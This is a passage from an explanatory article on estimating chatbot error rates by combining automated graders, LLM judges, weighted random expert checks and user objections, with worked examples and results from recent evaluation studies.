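Uniform random checks spend most of the experts' time on answers that the grader has already judged correctly. Active statistical inference, a method from Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, checks cases more often when the grader is unsure and then allows for their greater chance of selection. If *πᵢ* is the chance of checking conversation *i*, and *cᵢ* is 1 if an expert checks it and 0 if not, then

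estimate = (1 / *N*) Σ[*mᵢ* + (*xᵢ* − *mᵢ*)*cᵢ* / *πᵢ*]

Conversations that nobody checks contribute only the grader's verdict. Each checked conversation also adds a correction, weighted by one divided by that conversation's chance of being selected. If every conversation has the same chance, the method gives the same result as prediction-powered inference.

Suppose another grader flags 14.2 per cent of 100,000 answers as wrong. Every flagged answer is wrong, but the grader misses some other errors. It is confident about 90,000 answers and unsure about the other 10,000.

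| | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Expert checks | 700 | 300 |
| Chance of a check | 1 in 129 | 1 in 33 |
| Missed errors that experts find | 14 | 120 |
| Missed errors in the whole group | 1,800 | 4,000 |

The 5,800 missed errors add 5.8 points, bringing the estimate to 20 per cent. Without the weights, the developer would add 13.4 points for the 134 missed errors found in 1,000 checks and get 27.6 per cent. With the weights, the margin of error is about 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 checks spread evenly.

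This fails if the developer trusts the grader's confidence too much. Suppose the developer spends 990 checks on the unsure group and ten on the confident one. Each of the ten then represents 9,000 conversations. About four times in five, the experts will find no missed errors among the ten, and the estimate will typically be 1.8 points too low. If they find one, that single error will add 9 points to the estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) limits this risk by mixing uncertainty-based sampling with uniform sampling, so that no conversation is too unlikely to be selected.

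### What graders save in practice

Zrnic and Candès found that their method could use more than 80 per cent fewer labels than a classical sample required, in tests that included opinion polls, census data and protein research. The gains have been smaller in recent tests on AI answers.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence. The true accuracy was 80.54 per cent. When they divided 200 checks among the groups in proportion to size, the typical error of the estimated accuracy was 2.46 points, slightly below the 2.8 points expected from a simple random sample. When they split the checks equally, the error rose to 4.56 points, because tiny groups received as many checks as large ones. The model's stated confidence was often too high, but this did not bias the estimates,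 because the researchers used it only to form the groups.

They also tested models as judges of one another's answers. Humans check some of the answers to measure how often the judge accepts right and wrong ones, and the researchers use those rates to correct its verdicts on the rest. This method would have needed fewer human labels than direct checking for only six of 56 pairs of models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84 per cent of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 was usually right, so a judge could score well by accepting most answers, even if it was poor at recognising wrong ones. The comparison favours the judges, because it leaves out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to test them on.

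Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend that developers start by grouping conversations by the grader's score. People then check a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and the developer averages their verdicts, weighting each group by its size. With ten groups, adding the best correction of the kind they tested reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5 per cent in their main comparisons. Sampling some conversations at higher rates than others sometimes gave larger gains, but it could also increase the error when the grader was confident about answers on which people's verdicts varied.

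*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) applies the same ideas to avoid neglecting particular groups. Its method assigns more of the human labelling to demographic groups whose opinions a model predicts badly, while keeping some chance of selection for everyone. A chatbot developer could do the same for languages in which its grader is unreliable. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a method for choosing which models to consult on a case and which cases to send to a person, and includes an example of checking medical AI after its release.

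### Errors that graders miss

A grader may miss the same errors as the chatbot it is grading. In their experiment with planted errors, such as a swapped cause and effect or a vital condition deleted from a command, Don-Yehiya and colleagues also asked a larger and a smaller model to improve the answers, with and without a simulated user's complaint. They repeated this test on answers that had drawn real complaints. In both tests, a stronger model judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem, and separately compared the revisions made with and without the complaint.

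| | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it | Judge preferred the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The complaints helped every time. Just telling the larger model that something was wrong raised the share of planted errors it fixed to 89.7 per cent. The last column covers cases where only one of the two answers fixed the problem. In those cases, the judge often preferred the answer that hadn't fixed it or declared a tie. It did best with the smaller model's planted errors, probably because errors that a weak model couldn't fix were still easy for the judge to see.

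The same judge had identified the fixes when the researchers told it what the problem was. It had trouble detecting the problem when comparing two long answers, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that it tended to favour changes in style. This suggests that a developer should give its judge any objection a user has made, though the judge may then accept mistaken objections too readily.

The results for real complaints are weaker evidence than those for planted errors. When a human and the model each judged whether a revision had fixed the problem, they agreed well on planted errors (Cohen's kappa was 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). No one checked the judge's preferences by hand, because people found the long answers too hard to compare. Some users' complaints may also have been mistaken, in which case the judge would have been right to reject the "fixed" answer.

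Random expert checks can correct for a grader's blind spots even when nobody knows what those blind spots are. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) includes a test in which every model judge fails on the same roughly 8 per cent of cases. The estimates remained valid because they relied on randomly chosen human checks, and the judges affected only how many checks the method needed. Adding more graders cannot replace these checks, since all the graders can miss the same error.

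The correction works only for errors that the experts can detect. If experts find 200 errors in every 1,000 answers but miss another 50, their estimates of the error rate will average about 20 per cent when the true rate is 25. Checking more answers won't close that gap. An expert who looks up the passport rule on the same outdated websites as the chatbot will approve the wrong answer. Experts therefore need primary sources and knowledge of the subject, and they should reach a verdict before seeing the grader's.

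### Rare errors

Random checks are a poor way to find rare errors. If an error occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, the chance that 1,000 random checks include no example of it is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.90

At least one volunteer is more likely to report an error on a busy service, because more people see it. The table compares 1,000 random checks with volunteered objections at rates of 0.12 per cent, as in the passport case, and 2 per cent.

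| Conversations | Conversations with the error | Chance that the checks include it | Chance of an objection if *h* = 0.12% | If *h* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 10% | 1% | 18% |
| 1 million | 100 | 10% | 11% | 87% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 10% | 70% | Over 99% |

With a million conversations and an *h* of 2 per cent, the developer would have to check about 20,000 random conversations to be as likely to find the error as it is by reading the objections users volunteer. If users dispute 0.02 per cent of right answers, as in the passport case, a million conversations also produce about 200 mistaken objections to sort through. That is still far less work than 20,000 checks, and one objector who cites the embassy's website can settle whether the answer is wrong.

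However, at the passport case's objection rate, volunteers do no better than random checks until the service is very large, and they never help if *h* is zero.

### Using objections and random checks together

A developer can use objections to find errors and random checks to measure how common they are:

1. Check each objection against a reliable source, and write down exactly what was wrong. In the passport case, this produces the false three-month rule.
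2. Search all the conversations for the same error. Suppose a program marks 9,600 of the 50,000 passport conversations as containing the false rule. Staff check 200 of these at random, and 196 do contain it. They also check 200 of the other 40,400, and find it in three more, perhaps in different words. The estimate is 9,600 × 0.98 + 40,400 × 0.015, or about 10,000 affected conversations.
3. Separately, check a random sample of all conversations to estimate the overall error rate. This can also reveal common errors that nobody has disputed.
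4. Ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, and report the result separately from the error rate.

The developer can include conversations with objections in its estimate of the overall error rate if it records how it chose each conversation. Suppose 600 of 100,000 conversations contain an objection, and experts check 200 of those at random and 800 of the rest.

| | With an objection | Without one |
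|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 600 | 99,400 |
| Checked | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong answers among those checked | 130 (65%) | 160 (20%) |
| Estimated wrong answers in the group | 390 | 19,880 |
| Estimated right answers in the group | 210 | 79,520 |

Simply pooling the checks would give 290 errors in 1,000, or 29 per cent. Weighting each group by its true size, as Hansen and Hurwitz did with late replies, gives 20,270 errors in 100,000, or about 20 per cent. The same table also supplies the two objection rates that the developer could not learn from objections alone:

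*h* = 390 / 20,270 = 1.9 per cent

*g* = 210 / 79,730 = 0.26 per cent

An objection is therefore about seven times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one. With enough checks on each topic, the developer could estimate *h* separately for travel documents and programming, and use those estimates to correct a ranking based on objections.

These rates can go out of date because users and the errors they see change. A grader's accuracy can change too. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a grader's error rates can depend on the work it is grading, so a developer cannot in general apply error rates measured on one AI agent to another. After a major update, the developer should have experts check a new random sample before relying on the old rates or the old correction.
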